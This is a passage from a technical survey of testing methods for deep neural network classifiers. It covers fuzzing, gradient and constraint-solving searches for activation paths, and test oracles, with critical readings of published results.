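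Li and colleagues also designed a seed-selection rule that changes during the run. Early on, it mainly favours seeds that the fuzzer has rarely chosen. Later, it gives more weight to recent gains in coverage, even small ones. In a run of 16 rounds, a gain of 0.01 counts as about 0.01 at the start, 0.1 halfway through and 0.76 at the end. With this rule, k-multisection coverage of LeNet-1 reached 86.1%, compared with 79.9% for random seed choice. On VGG16, the figures were 50.9% and 46.8%. On a CIFAR-10 network, however, strong neuron activation coverage was lower with the rule (37.5%) than with random choice (40.3%).

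For the improved genetic search, Li and colleagues report coverage gains of about 12% on VGG16 and about 40% on the LeNet networks, but their summary of the results doesn't state the baseline. A 40% gain over another fuzzer would be impressive, but over the initial seeds it would be unremarkable. DeepSmartFuzzer with random seed choice had already raised LeNet-1's k-multisection coverage from the initial seeds' 37.8% to 79.9%, a gain of 42 percentage points.

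### Running many inputs at once

A graphics processor can run a network on a hundred inputs in little more time than it needs for one. The fuzzer in Zhang and Sui's *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (June 2026) therefore processes a whole batch at every stage of the loop, including seed choice, mutation and coverage measurement. Each seed has a lowest and highest allowed value for every input dimension, which for an image means every colour value of every pixel. A failure is an input within these ranges that the network misclassifies.

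The fuzzer also uses the ranges to set the size of each mutation. If dimension d can vary from l to u, its step size is

step = s × (u − l)

where the scale factor s is between 0 and 1. With s = 0.1, it takes about ten steps to cross any range. Suppose one dimension has a range of 0.2 and another a range of 0.02. Their steps are 0.02 and 0.002. A simpler version of the fuzzer uses the average range for every dimension, so both steps would be 0.011. That is over half the width of the narrow range but only about a twentieth of the wide one. After each mutation, the fuzzer moves any value outside its range back to the nearest end. It also raises s each time it chooses the same seed again, from 0.1 to 0.19 on the second occasion. Half of its mutations use gradients, while the rest use random noise or push values towards the ends of their ranges.

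Zhang and Sui compared this fuzzer with a loop that handles one input at a time and uses a fixed step size:

| Images | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, batched | Failures, one at a time | Failures, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

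The batched fuzzer handled up to 40 times as many inputs per second as the slower loop and found up to about four times as many failures, although it had less time. The slower loop had 60 seconds for each seed, while the batched fuzzer had 60 seconds for a whole batch. On TinyImageNet, this gave the slower loop more than three hours and the batched fuzzer one minute.

The 40-fold figure probably overstates the advantage over existing tools. Zhang and Sui wrote the slower loop themselves and present it as the design behind DeepHunter. But Xie and colleagues state that DeepHunter already runs the network on mutated images in batches, and TensorFuzz does so too. The new fuzzer also mutates images and measures coverage in batches, which saves more time, but the experiments don't show how much.

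The number of failures needs even more caution. At 417.9 inputs per second, one minute on each of the three traffic-sign networks gives about 75,200 inputs, and the fuzzer counted 75,208 failures, so nearly every input seems to have failed. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet suggests a failure rate of about 98%. This is probably because the fuzzer returns failures to the corpus and strongly favours them as seeds. It chooses seeds in proportion to a score called energy, which is 100 for a failure and 10 for an input that only adds coverage. A slightly altered version of a failing image will usually fail too, so many of the 75,208 failures may be variations on the same few mistakes. The number of initial seeds that led to a failure would be a better basis for comparison.

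Zhang and Sui attribute most of the improvement to batching. Using a separate step size for each dimension increased failures by only 2% to 9% over a single average step. Separate step sizes helped more when s was small, with 38% more failures on TinyImageNet at s = 0.05, but the average step did better at s = 0.3. In a fixed time, larger batches allow fewer rounds of mutation per seed, so the number of failures per seed fell as the batch grew from 10 to 50 and then to 99.

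### When a run stalls

One of DeepHunter's runs shows how a fuzzer can get stuck. Guided by neuron coverage, it generated 24 batches for ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 classifier, and then found nothing that raised coverage. Without new seeds, every later image was one mutation away from an image already in the corpus. The limits kept those mutations mild, and the run ended without finding a failure. This didn't show that the network was reliable, because DeepHunter found between 6,100 and 7,900 failures in it with the other five criteria.

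Demir and colleagues had the opposite problem. Almost every input counted as new under TensorFuzz's original distance threshold, so they had to raise it for each of their networks. Planned search can also stall. No fuzzer in their comparison raised neuron coverage on LeNet-1, so the tree search received no reward and did little better than random choice.

The tester can detect most of these problems by recording coverage, the size of the corpus, the number of rejected mutations and the initial seed behind each failure:

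| What the records show | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage is flat and there are few failures | The criterion is too coarse, or the mutations are too weak | Use a finer criterion, or keep some inputs that add no coverage so that mutations can build up |
| Nearly every mutated input joins the corpus | The criterion treats tiny differences as new | Raise the distance threshold or use fewer sections |
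| The limits reject most mutations | The seeds have little room left to change | Return to less altered seeds, or relax the limits and check the images |
| Most failures come from a few initial seeds | The seed rule favours productive or recent seeds too strongly | Take seeds in turn, or limit the mutations for each initial seed |
| Failures increase but look alike | The fuzzer keeps mutating inputs that already fail | Remove failures from the corpus or reduce their weight |
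| Planned search does no better than random choice | Too few mutations earn a reward | Reward partial progress, such as moving a neuron closer to its threshold |

Coverage can go flat late in a run simply because the fuzzer has reached everything its mutations can reach. A quick check is to add a new kind of mutation, such as rotation in a run that has used only noise and blur. If coverage rises again, the old mutations were limiting it. If it stays flat, the tester can try a finer criterion or stop the run.

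## Steering an input towards a chosen path

The fuzzers in the last section keep any mutated image that adds coverage, no matter which neurons were responsible. But a tester may want more inputs that share the unusual activation pattern of one failure, or may want to know whether any input can switch on a neuron that stayed off for a whole run. Random mutation may never produce such inputs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that mutation and fuzzing generate plenty of data but can't guarantee that a particular test objective will be met.

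In this section, a path means an activation pattern, and the target can be a whole pattern or a single neuron. To reach a target, the tester has to describe it neuron by neuron and be able to tell which changes to the input bring the network closer to it. The two main methods are gradient search and constraint solving. Gradient search changes the input in small steps, in the direction that raises or lowers the chosen neurons' values. Constraint solving expresses the pattern as a set of inequalities and calculates an input that satisfies them all.

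### DeepXplore's objective

DeepXplore uses gradients to pursue two goals at once. It tests several networks trained for the same task, and it looks for an input on which they disagree while also trying to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. It starts with an input x that all the networks put in the same class c, picks one network j at random to be the dissenter, and increases

objective = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ × fₙ(x)

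Here Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence in class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of the inactive neuron n. The first two terms grow when network j's confidence in class c falls and the other networks' confidence does not. The last term grows with the neuron's output. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance these goals.

Suppose three networks classify a picture as a car with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the third is the one chosen to disagree, and the chosen neuron outputs 0.2. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the objective is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.77. If a change to the picture lowers the confidences to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3 and raises the neuron's output to 0.5, the objective rises to 1.40, and nearly all of the increase comes from the networks' disagreement rather than from the neuron.

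At each step, DeepXplore picks a new inactive neuron at random, calculates the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, adjusts the gradient so that the change could happen in practice, and adds a multiple of it to the image. The search therefore never concentrates on one neuron for long. It stops when the networks disagree, so an input can count as a success without activating any of the chosen neurons.

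Pei and colleagues ran it from 2,000 test inputs for each of their fifteen networks and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. To see what the neuron term contributed, they ran three experiments on handwritten digits with λ₂ set to 0 and then to 1:

| Experiment | Average distance from the seed, without and with the term | Neuron coverage, without and with | Disagreements, without and with |
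|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9, 283.3 | 69.4%, 70.6% | 871, 776 |
| 2 | 194.6, 253.2 | 66.7%, 67.8% | 789, 680 |
| 3 | 170.8, 182.7 | 68.9%, 70.2% | 734, 658 |

The term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile because the generated images became more diverse. But they measure diversity as the total pixel difference between each generated image and its seed. A higher total shows that the images changed more, but they could all have changed in the same way.

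With a different target, DeepXplore also reached 100% neuron coverage on each network, in under 8 seconds for digits and about 45 seconds for ImageNet. For the image and driving networks, these figures exclude the fully connected layers, because Pei and colleagues found some neurons there very hard to activate. A tester would want a directed search for exactly these neurons. When gradient search fails to activate one of them, the tester can't tell whether no input activates it or the search missed an input that does.

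### DLFuzz and the choice of neurons

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same job, and they can't be too alike. When Pei and colleagues compared two copies of LeNet-1 whose training sets differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed this requirement by comparing a network's answer on the changed image with its own answer on the original. Their objective is

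objective = Σᵢ cᵢ − c + λ × Σᵢ nᵢ

where c is the network's confidence in its original answer, the cᵢ are its confidences in the next k most likely classes, and the nᵢ are the outputs of m chosen neurons. By default k is 4 and m is 10. DLFuzz also works more like a fuzzer than DeepXplore does. It keeps a changed image for further changes if the image adds enough coverage and stays very close to the original.

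The tester can choose the m neurons in four ways:

- those that past tests activated most often;
- those that past tests activated least often;
- those with the largest weights, which may influence other neurons more;
- those whose outputs are closest to the activation threshold.

In trials on two networks, all four ways of choosing neurons raised neuron coverage by similar amounts. The first, which picks neurons that past tests have often activated, seemed slightly better than the rest. This is strange if the neuron term works as intended, because those neurons add no coverage when they fire again. One possible explanation is that they are usually on for the current image too, so they provide a gradient to follow, while rarely activated neurons often provide none. It is also possible that the choice of neurons matters little and most of the new coverage comes from pushing the image towards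 another class.

Compared with DeepXplore on six networks, DLFuzz generated 339% more failing inputs on average, with changes about 90% smaller, and reached 1.1% to 5.6% higher neuron coverage. Much of the difference in failing inputs comes from how the two tools count, because DeepXplore moves on to the next seed image after one disagreement, whereas DLFuzz can collect several failures from the same image. The counts are also small. Each comparison started from 20 images, and on one digit network DeepXplore found 20 failures and DLFuzz found 47. The smaller changes are a clearer advantage. Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 of DLFuzz's failing images and found none in which the subject had changed.

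DLFuzz took less time per failure than DeepXplore on five of the networks, but on ResNet50 it took 16.7 seconds against DeepXplore's 10.5. The DLFuzz paper attributes this to the time needed to choose among some 94,000 neurons, so careful targeting takes longer on larger networks.

### Why an inactive neuron gives no direction

Both objectives use the neuron's output, which causes a problem with ReLUs. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum z is below zero, whether z is −0.1 or −50, and a small change to the input leaves the output at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, so it gives no direction for changing the input.

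DeepXplore's main experiments used a threshold of zero. An inactive ReLU's term in the objective then contributes no gradient until the disagreement term happens to switch the neuron on. This may partly explain why the neuron term added so little coverage, although the comparison in the table used a threshold of 0.25, which leaves a gradient for neurons with small positive outputs. A threshold of zero also undermines DLFuzz's fourth strategy, because the outputs of inactive ReLUs don't show which are close to switching on.

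The usual remedy is to raise the sum z instead of the neuron's output. z still has a slope when it is negative, and its value shows how far the neuron is from turning on. But this fixes only the chosen neuron. If every neuron that feeds it is off, z is also constant and has no gradient. This is unlikely in a wide layer, where some of the feeding neurons will usually be on, but it happens immediately in the three-neuron network.

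### Reaching pattern 101 by gradient

In that network h₁ has the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1, h₂ has x₁ − x₂, and h₃ has h₁ + h₂ − 0.98. Suppose the tester starts at (0.3, 0.6) and wants pattern 101, which occupies only a small region near the corner (1, 1). At the start all three neurons are off. With h₁ and h₂ both at zero, the sum of h₃ is −0.98, and no small change to the input alters it, so trying to raise h₃ directly would fail.

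The tester has to raise h₁'s sum first. Its gradient is (1, 1), so the search adds 0.1 to each coordinate, and one step is enough to switch h₁ on. Now h₃'s sum depends on the input through h₁, and its gradient is also (1, 1). The search continues in steps of 0.1 and holds any coordinate that reaches 1 at that value:

| Step | Input | Sum of h₁ | Sum of h₃ | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.6) | −0.1 | −0.98 | 000 |
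| 1 | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.1 | −0.88 | 100 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.3 | −0.68 | 100 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.5 | −0.48 | 100 |
| 4 | (0.7, 1) | 0.7 | −0.28 | 100 |
| 5 | (0.8, 1) | 0.8 | −0.18 | 100 |
| 6 | (0.9, 1) | 0.9 | −0.08 | 100 |
| 7 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.02 | 101 |

It takes seven steps to reach a pattern that only one input in ten thousand has. A coverage-guided fuzzer using neuron coverage would detect useful events only at steps 1 and 7, while the gradient also gives a direction at each of the five steps between them.

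The search succeeded partly by luck. The target region is in a corner of the square, which stopped the search there. The steps are five times as long as the region's sides, so the search would probably have jumped over a region that small in the middle of the square. The starting point also helped, because h₂ was already off. From (0.6, 0.3), the same procedure switches h₁ on in one step and h₃ on in three more, but it ends at (1, 0.4) with pattern 111, because nothing in the procedure switches h₂ off.

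To aim at a whole pattern, the tester can add up the shortfalls of all the neurons that are in the wrong state:

loss = Σ max(0, −zᵢ) over neurons that should be on + Σ max(0, zᵢ) over neurons that should be off

The loss is zero when every neuron is in the right state, leaving aside sums of exactly zero. At (0.6, 0.3), with 101 as the target, the sums are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.68, so the loss is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.68 = 1.08. Following this loss downhill in steps of 0.1 reaches (1, 1) after eight steps. The search first raises h₃ with the help of h₂, which gives pattern 111, then lowers h₂, which turns h₃ off again, and repeats this before it reaches (1, 1). Neurons often share inputs, so correcting one can put another in the wrong state. With thousands of neurons in the target pattern, gradient search can easily settle at a point where every small step increases the loss, although many neurons are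 still in the wrong state.

### Solving for a pattern

Constraint solving avoids the step-by-step search. For pattern 101, h₁ must be on, h₂ off and h₃ on. Because h₂ outputs zero, h₃'s sum is simply h₁ − 0.98, and the conditions become

x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0

x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0

x₁ + x₂ − 1.98 > 0

with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The third inequality already implies the first. The point (0.995, 0.995) satisfies them all, because its coordinates add up to 1.99 and their difference is zero. So does (0.99, 0.995), which meets every condition with at least 0.005 to spare.

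Pattern 001 has no solution, because with h₁ and h₂ off, the condition on h₃ becomes −0.98 > 0. A solver can report that the pattern is impossible, while gradient search would only fail to find a suitable input, without showing that none exists.

### Concolic testing

Solving for every pattern is out of the question in a network of any size, so a tester needs a way to choose which ones to try. Concolic testing, a method from ordinary software testing, alternates between running a program on actual inputs ("concrete" execution) and reasoning about a path with formulas ("symbolic" execution). Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it to networks in a tool called DeepConcolic. For neuron coverage, it works as follows:

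1. Start with one input and a list of neurons that no test has yet activated.
2. Run the network on the existing tests and find the test and neuron that are closest to success, judged by the neuron's value before the ReLU.
3. Write down a new pattern in which that neuron is on and every neuron in the earlier layers keeps its present state.
4. Use linear programming to find the input closest to the existing test that has this pattern.
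5. Add the new input to the tests if it lies close enough to an image whose correct class is known. Otherwise try again until a cost limit runs out.

Step 2 needs an adjustment because typical values differ between layers. If the lowest values are around −10 in one layer and around −100 in the next, a neuron at −2 in the second layer is relatively closer to switching on than a neuron at −1 in the first. DeepConcolic multiplies each value by a factor for its layer so that values from different layers are comparable.

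In the three-neuron network, whether the search succeeds can depend on the starting test. If the only test is (0.3, 0.6) and the target is h₃, step 3 keeps h₁ and h₂ off and so requires pattern 001, which is impossible. If (0.4, 0.7) is also among the tests, step 2 selects it because h₃'s sum is −0.88 there instead of −0.98. Step 3 then looks for pattern 101, and the solver finds an input just beyond (0.98, 1). A failed attempt in DeepConcolic therefore rules out only one combination of earlier states, and another might still activate the neuron.

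Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic's neuron coverage with DeepXplore's on two image classifiers, which they identify only by their training data. Each tool started from a single random image. The two versions of DeepConcolic measure the change to an image differently, by the largest change to any pixel or by the number of pixels changed:

| Images | DeepConcolic, largest change | DeepConcolic, pixels changed | DeepXplore, three kinds of change |
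|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6% | 95.9% | 80.8% to 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 98.6% | 77.6% to 83.3% |

DeepConcolic reached higher coverage every time, but it was allowed up to 12 hours and DeepXplore finished in seconds, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better in equal time. DeepConcolic's second version uses a numerical optimiser instead of linear programming, because the number of changed pixels is not a linear measure. The highest CIFAR-10 figure is therefore not evidence for constraint solving in the strict sense.

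The method worked less well on harder targets. For sign-sign coverage and boundary coverage, Sun and colleagues started from 1,000 images and tried only a subset of the neurons. Even so, boundary coverage stayed low, and sign-sign coverage was too slow to measure with the optimiser. The share of tests that were adversarial examples also varied erratically, and which network looked weaker depended on how the tool measured distance. With neuron coverage as the goal, the share was 13.9% on MNIST and 0.8% on CIFAR-10 when the tool limited the largest change to any pixel, but 0.5% and 5.6% when it limited the number of pixels changed.

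### Staying on one path while changing the answer

A tester can also hold the path fixed and look for an input that follows it but produces a different output. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepCheck, a tool that does this by translating a ReLU network into an ordinary program. Each neuron becomes an if-statement that passes on the neuron's sum if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. An image's path through the network then becomes a path through the program.

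DeepCheck treats one or two pixels as unknowns and keeps the rest fixed. Each neuron's sum becomes a constant plus a multiple of each unknown pixel. The tool then uses Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for pixel values that keep every neuron in its original state, stay within the allowed range and give another class the highest score.

Suppose, as before, that the example network answers "yes" when h₃ is above 0.01. The input (0.992, 0.5) has pattern 111 and gets "no". With x₂ held at 0.5, the pattern requires x₁ > 0.99, and a "yes" requires h₃ = 2x₁ − 1.98 > 0.01, or x₁ > 0.995. Raising x₁ to any value above 0.995 and up to 1 therefore changes the answer without changing the path.

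Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and four layers of ten neurons, using one training image of each digit. Each image had between 1 and 47 pixels that could change the answer on their own. For pairs, they tested only the 39 pixels that seemed most important in each image, which makes 741 pairs per image. Between 48 and 651 of these pairs could change the answer.

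DeepCheck scores each pixel's importance by multiplying its value by its coefficient in the formula for the predicted class. This coefficient is the gradient, and DeepCheck sets a neuron's coefficients to zero when the neuron is off. Testing pixels in order of importance found a successful one within 21 attempts for every image. For the picture of a 3, it took 21 attempts, while starting from the top left would have taken 346. Gradients and solvers work well together here because the gradient determines which pixels to test first and the solver determines whether each one works.

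The counts come from ten images and a very small network with 92% accuracy, which is poor for handwritten digits, so they are weak evidence about good classifiers. However, all these misclassified inputs followed paths that a correctly classified training image had already exercised. A fuzzer that keeps only inputs with new patterns would discard every one of them unless it checked for failures separately.

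### How hard it is to hit a target

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output that meets given linear conditions. "NP-complete" means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but no one knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The paper is often cited as proof that testing networks is intractable, but its result applies to this particular verification problem.

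The problem is much easier when a complete activation pattern is fixed, because linear programming can solve it in a time that grows manageably with the size of the network. The difficulty comes from the neurons whose states the tester leaves open. Requiring only that h₃ be on leaves four combinations of h₁ and h₂ to consider, and with n undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ. A single neuron deep in the network is therefore a harder target than a full pattern. Its sum is in effect the output of a smaller network, so the problem has the same form as the one in *Reluplex*. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that deciding whether any set of tests can meet one of their coverage requirements is NP-complete.

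DeepConcolic avoids the difficulty by holding all the earlier layers fixed, so it misses solutions that need a different combination. Reluplex can search across combinations. It temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input, corrects the mismatches one at a time, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only for neurons it has repeatedly had to correct. As the solver derives tighter limits on each neuron's sum, many neurons turn out to have only one possible state. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was enough to determine the states of all the others.

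Reluplex was tested on prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. On eight simple questions, all of which had a solution, it took between 2 and 93 seconds each. Z3 solved none of them within four hours, although DeepCheck could use Z3 productively with the activation pattern fixed. Harder questions took Reluplex far longer. It needed an average of about 2.7 hours to check one property on each of 41 networks, and ran out of time on four others. The worst case is therefore not typical, but networks with 300 neurons and five inputs were already demanding, and an image classifier has far more of both.

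### Rounding

Rounding errors can make a solver's answer wrong even when its method is correct. Solvers that use exact fractions avoid these errors, but Katz and colleagues say they are at least ten times slower. Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the result but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Rounding matters most when a tester wants to rule out a path, because an input the solver finds can be checked by running the network on it, while a claim that no input exists has no such easy check.

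The network also rounds its numbers. Many networks use 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00000006 apart between 0.5 and 1. A solver might return x₁ = 0.980000001 and x₂ = 1, which meets the conditions for pattern 101 by a billionth. The network can't represent that value of x₁ exactly, so h₃ may be off when the network runs.

Storing an input as an image rounds it even more coarsely, because a pixel normally has only 256 levels. The point (0.9901, 0.9901) has pattern 101, since its coordinates add to 1.9802. The nearest pixel level to 0.9901 is 252 out of 255, or about 0.9882. Two pixels at that level add to only 1.9765, so h₃ switches off and the saved image has pattern 100. Of the 65,536 possible two-pixel images, 12 have pattern 101.

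Searching for the closest input, as DeepConcolic does, makes these problems worse, because the closest input on a new path usually lies at that path's edge. The newly activated neuron then outputs almost zero and barely affects later layers. Requiring each target neuron's sum to exceed zero by a set margin makes the result more robust and the test more meaningful. The tester should also round the input to its final format, run the real network on it and record the pattern again.

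### Inputs that reach the path but resemble nothing real

Gradients and sets of inequalities contain no information about what photographs look like. If the only requirement is that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, a solution may be a speckled image that no camera would produce.

DeepXplore restricts how an input can be changed. Its lighting rule brightens or darkens all pixels by the same amount, and two other rules imitate an object in front of the lens or specks of dirt on it. For Android malware detectors, it may only add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, so the app keeps working. These rules make the results more plausible but prevent the search from reaching many paths. Under the lighting rule, for instance, the search can move only along a single line through the space of images.

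DeepConcolic limits the distance from a known image instead. A test counts as an adversarial example only if it differs from that image by at most 0.3 in any pixel, or in at most 100 pixels. Both limits are generous for digits, where 100 pixels is about an eighth of the image. Some of the resulting pictures look like digits with black and white partly reversed. Tighter limits would exclude these, but they would also make more patterns appear unreachable. A solver's result that no input has a pattern holds only within the limits the tester set.

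### Larger networks

Work from 2026 has extended both methods, but aiming at a full path in a large network is not yet routine. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks and describes the same underlying approach, in which the solver splits on some ReLUs to guarantee that it finishes but can often avoid splitting.

Gradient search can run faster by changing and running many inputs at once, as the fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* does. This fuzzer follows the gradient of the classification error, so it pushes inputs towards wrong answers rather than a chosen neuron. Replacing that error with a path loss like the one above would let a tester steer a whole batch of seeds towards the same pattern. Trying many seeds at once should help because the outcome depends so much on the starting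 point.

For a network with more than a few hundred neurons, a sensible first step is gradient search on the pre-ReLU values, working from the earlier layers to the later ones. If the search stalls with only a few neurons in the wrong state, the tester can fix the full target pattern and pass it to a linear-programming solver, starting from the closest input found so far. The solver will either find an input that produces the pattern or show that none exists. If the target is a single neuron and the other neurons may take any state, an impossible result rules out only the pattern that was tried, and the tester can move on to the next closest seed.

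## Deciding whether a generated input shows a fault

An input that follows a new path reveals a fault only if the network's output is wrong, and a generated input comes without a correct answer to compare against. Guo and colleagues describe labelled test data as costly and labour-intensive to obtain, so nobody will label every image that a fuzzer produces. The fuzzer therefore needs an oracle that automatically decides whether an output is wrong.

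Networks also accept inputs that make no sense for their task. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares this with ordinary software, where a square-root function should raise an error for a negative number. An animal classifier given a picture of a car names an animal. The tester therefore has to check both that the input is valid and that the answer is wrong.

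### Disagreement between networks

DeepXplore counts a disagreement between networks trained for the same task as a failure. If a picture clearly shows one thing, and two networks label it a car while a third labels it a face, at least one network is wrong. Someone still has to look at the picture to find out which, because the third network may be right.

This oracle misses any mistake that all the networks share, and shared mistakes are likely when the networks learned from the same data. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, all three networks may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The oracle also raises false alarms on pictures with no clear answer. The networks may disagree about a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, although neither answer is really a mistake.

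The comparison also works between a network and a compressed copy of itself, which Odena and Goodfellow tried with TensorFuzz. Suppose the original scores a picture 4.03 for "cat" and 4.01 for "dog", and the copy scores it 4.02 and 4.04. Compression has changed the answer from cat to dog. But if the picture shows a dog, the copy is right and the original is wrong. The comparison misses every mistake the copy inherited and raises false alarms on ambiguous pictures, where the original's top two scores are so close that almost any disturbance would reverse them.

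### Outputs that should not change

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a change in the input should affect the output. *DeepRoad* (2018) uses the sine function as an example. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program's results for 0.7 and −0.7 are negatives of each other. For networks, the usual relation is that a small change to the input should not change the answer.

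*DeepTest* (2017) applied this to three networks that steer a car. A road in fog calls for the same steering as in clear weather, but a car can safely tolerate small differences in angle, so the relation allows some error:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ̂ is the human-labelled steering angle for the original photograph, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered photographs. The tester chooses λ. Angles are on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees, the car's maximum. Chauffeur, one of the networks, had an MSE of 0.06. If that figure uses the same scale, λ = 5 allows a squared error of 5 × 0.06 = 0.3, or an error of about 0.55 (13.7 degrees). A car could leave the road with a much smaller error. With λ = 1, the limit falls to about 6.1 degrees, but many more harmless deviations count as failures.

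Some changes to an input also change the correct answer. For example, a photograph rotated by 30 degrees may need different steering. DeepTest therefore ignores a simple transformation if it changes the network's average error by more than a set amount, ε. This removes false alarms but can also hide a serious fault, because a transformation that the network handles badly on most images also raises the average error. With ε = 0.03, the number of failures from simple transformations fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10.

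At λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures, including those from fog, rain and combined transformations, which bypass the ε filter. Its developers inspected the failures and judged 130 of them (2.1%) to be false alarms. This rate is low mainly because fog produced 4,448 of the failures but only 34 of the false alarms. The false-alarm rate for simple transformations was 8.2%. The developers were checking their own tool, and they describe the inspection as subjective.

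Rotating a digit can change its correct label. A 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still a 6, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, so a classifier that answers "9" is correct. Relations that compare only the network's two outputs also miss mistakes that appear in both, such as overlooking a cyclist in clear weather and again in fog. DeepTest can catch such a mistake because it compares the output with a human label. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) treats every violation of a relation as a failure but adds that a violation may need further analysis.

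### Numerical errors

Some outputs, such as "not a number", are wrong whatever the input shows. Many classifiers turn their scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a score reaches 100, its result is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as infinity. Dividing infinity by infinity then gives "not a number". Programmers can avoid this by first subtracting the highest score from all the scores.

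A fuzzer can detect these errors without a label or a second network. The oracle misses every wrong answer that is an ordinary number, which includes nearly all misclassifications. It rarely reports an error that didn't occur, but the error may not matter if it requires pixel values that no camera can produce, or if it occurs in a formula that only the training program uses.

### A written specification

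A specification combines permitted input ranges with a condition on the output. The fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* uses input ranges of this kind. A tester could require, for example, that a steering angle stay between −5 and 5 degrees for small changes to a photograph of a straight road. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that such output conditions can be direct translations of safety properties.

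A specification misses any fault that its conditions don't cover, and it raises false alarms if its permitted ranges include inputs with a different correct answer. The batch fuzzer's default condition requires the network to keep the class it predicted for the seed, which is a problem if that prediction was wrong. If the network classifies a seed showing a 4 as a 9, an altered copy that it also classifies as a 9 passes, while one that it correctly classifies as a 4 counts as a failure. Using only correctly classified seeds avoids this.

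### How many failing images are real mistakes

Most of these oracles assume that the altered input still belongs to the seed's class. Riccio and Tonella tested that assumption with 220 paid judges and five generators. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images from handwritten 5s and 100 from house-number 5s, and all but DeepJanus also produced 20 from ImageNet pizzas. Two judges looked at each image and either named what it showed or rejected it as invalid. The study excluded images on which the two judges disagreed about validity.

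DeepXplore, adapted here to test a single network, and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a network that generates images, and DeepJanus redraws the outline of a digit. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of valid images and the second is the share of those valid images that kept their class:

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
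|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

Sinvad's house numbers looked convincing, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5, so the network may have classified many of the others correctly. DeepXplore produced invalid images because its lighting change turned some pictures almost completely white or black.

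The house-number figures are less certain than the others. Judges agreed on validity for only 68% to 76% of those images, and excluding the rest probably removed many of the least clear ones. The surveys also didn't measure how often people misread ordinary house numbers, which are small and blurry, so part of DLFuzz's drop from 99% to 50% may be due to the original photographs. The ImageNet samples are tiny; Sinvad's 60%, for example, is six images out of ten.

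*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 judges to compare three kinds of image-generating network on digits, house numbers, small photographs and two ImageNet classes. The totals over all its trials are:

| Image generator | Failing images | Valid | Valid and same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 351 | 215 (61%) | 116 (33%) |
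| Generative adversarial network | 694 | 454 (65%) | 202 (29%) |
| Diffusion model | 774 | 508 (66%) | 316 (41%) |

Only 35% of the failing images were confirmed mistakes. The remaining 65% include images on which the judges disagreed, so some of them may have been good tests. Ranking the generators by failures alone can also put them in the wrong order. With larger changes to house numbers, the diffusion model produced 95 failures, of which only 4 were valid and kept their class, while the adversarial network produced 83, of which 15 were valid and kept their class.

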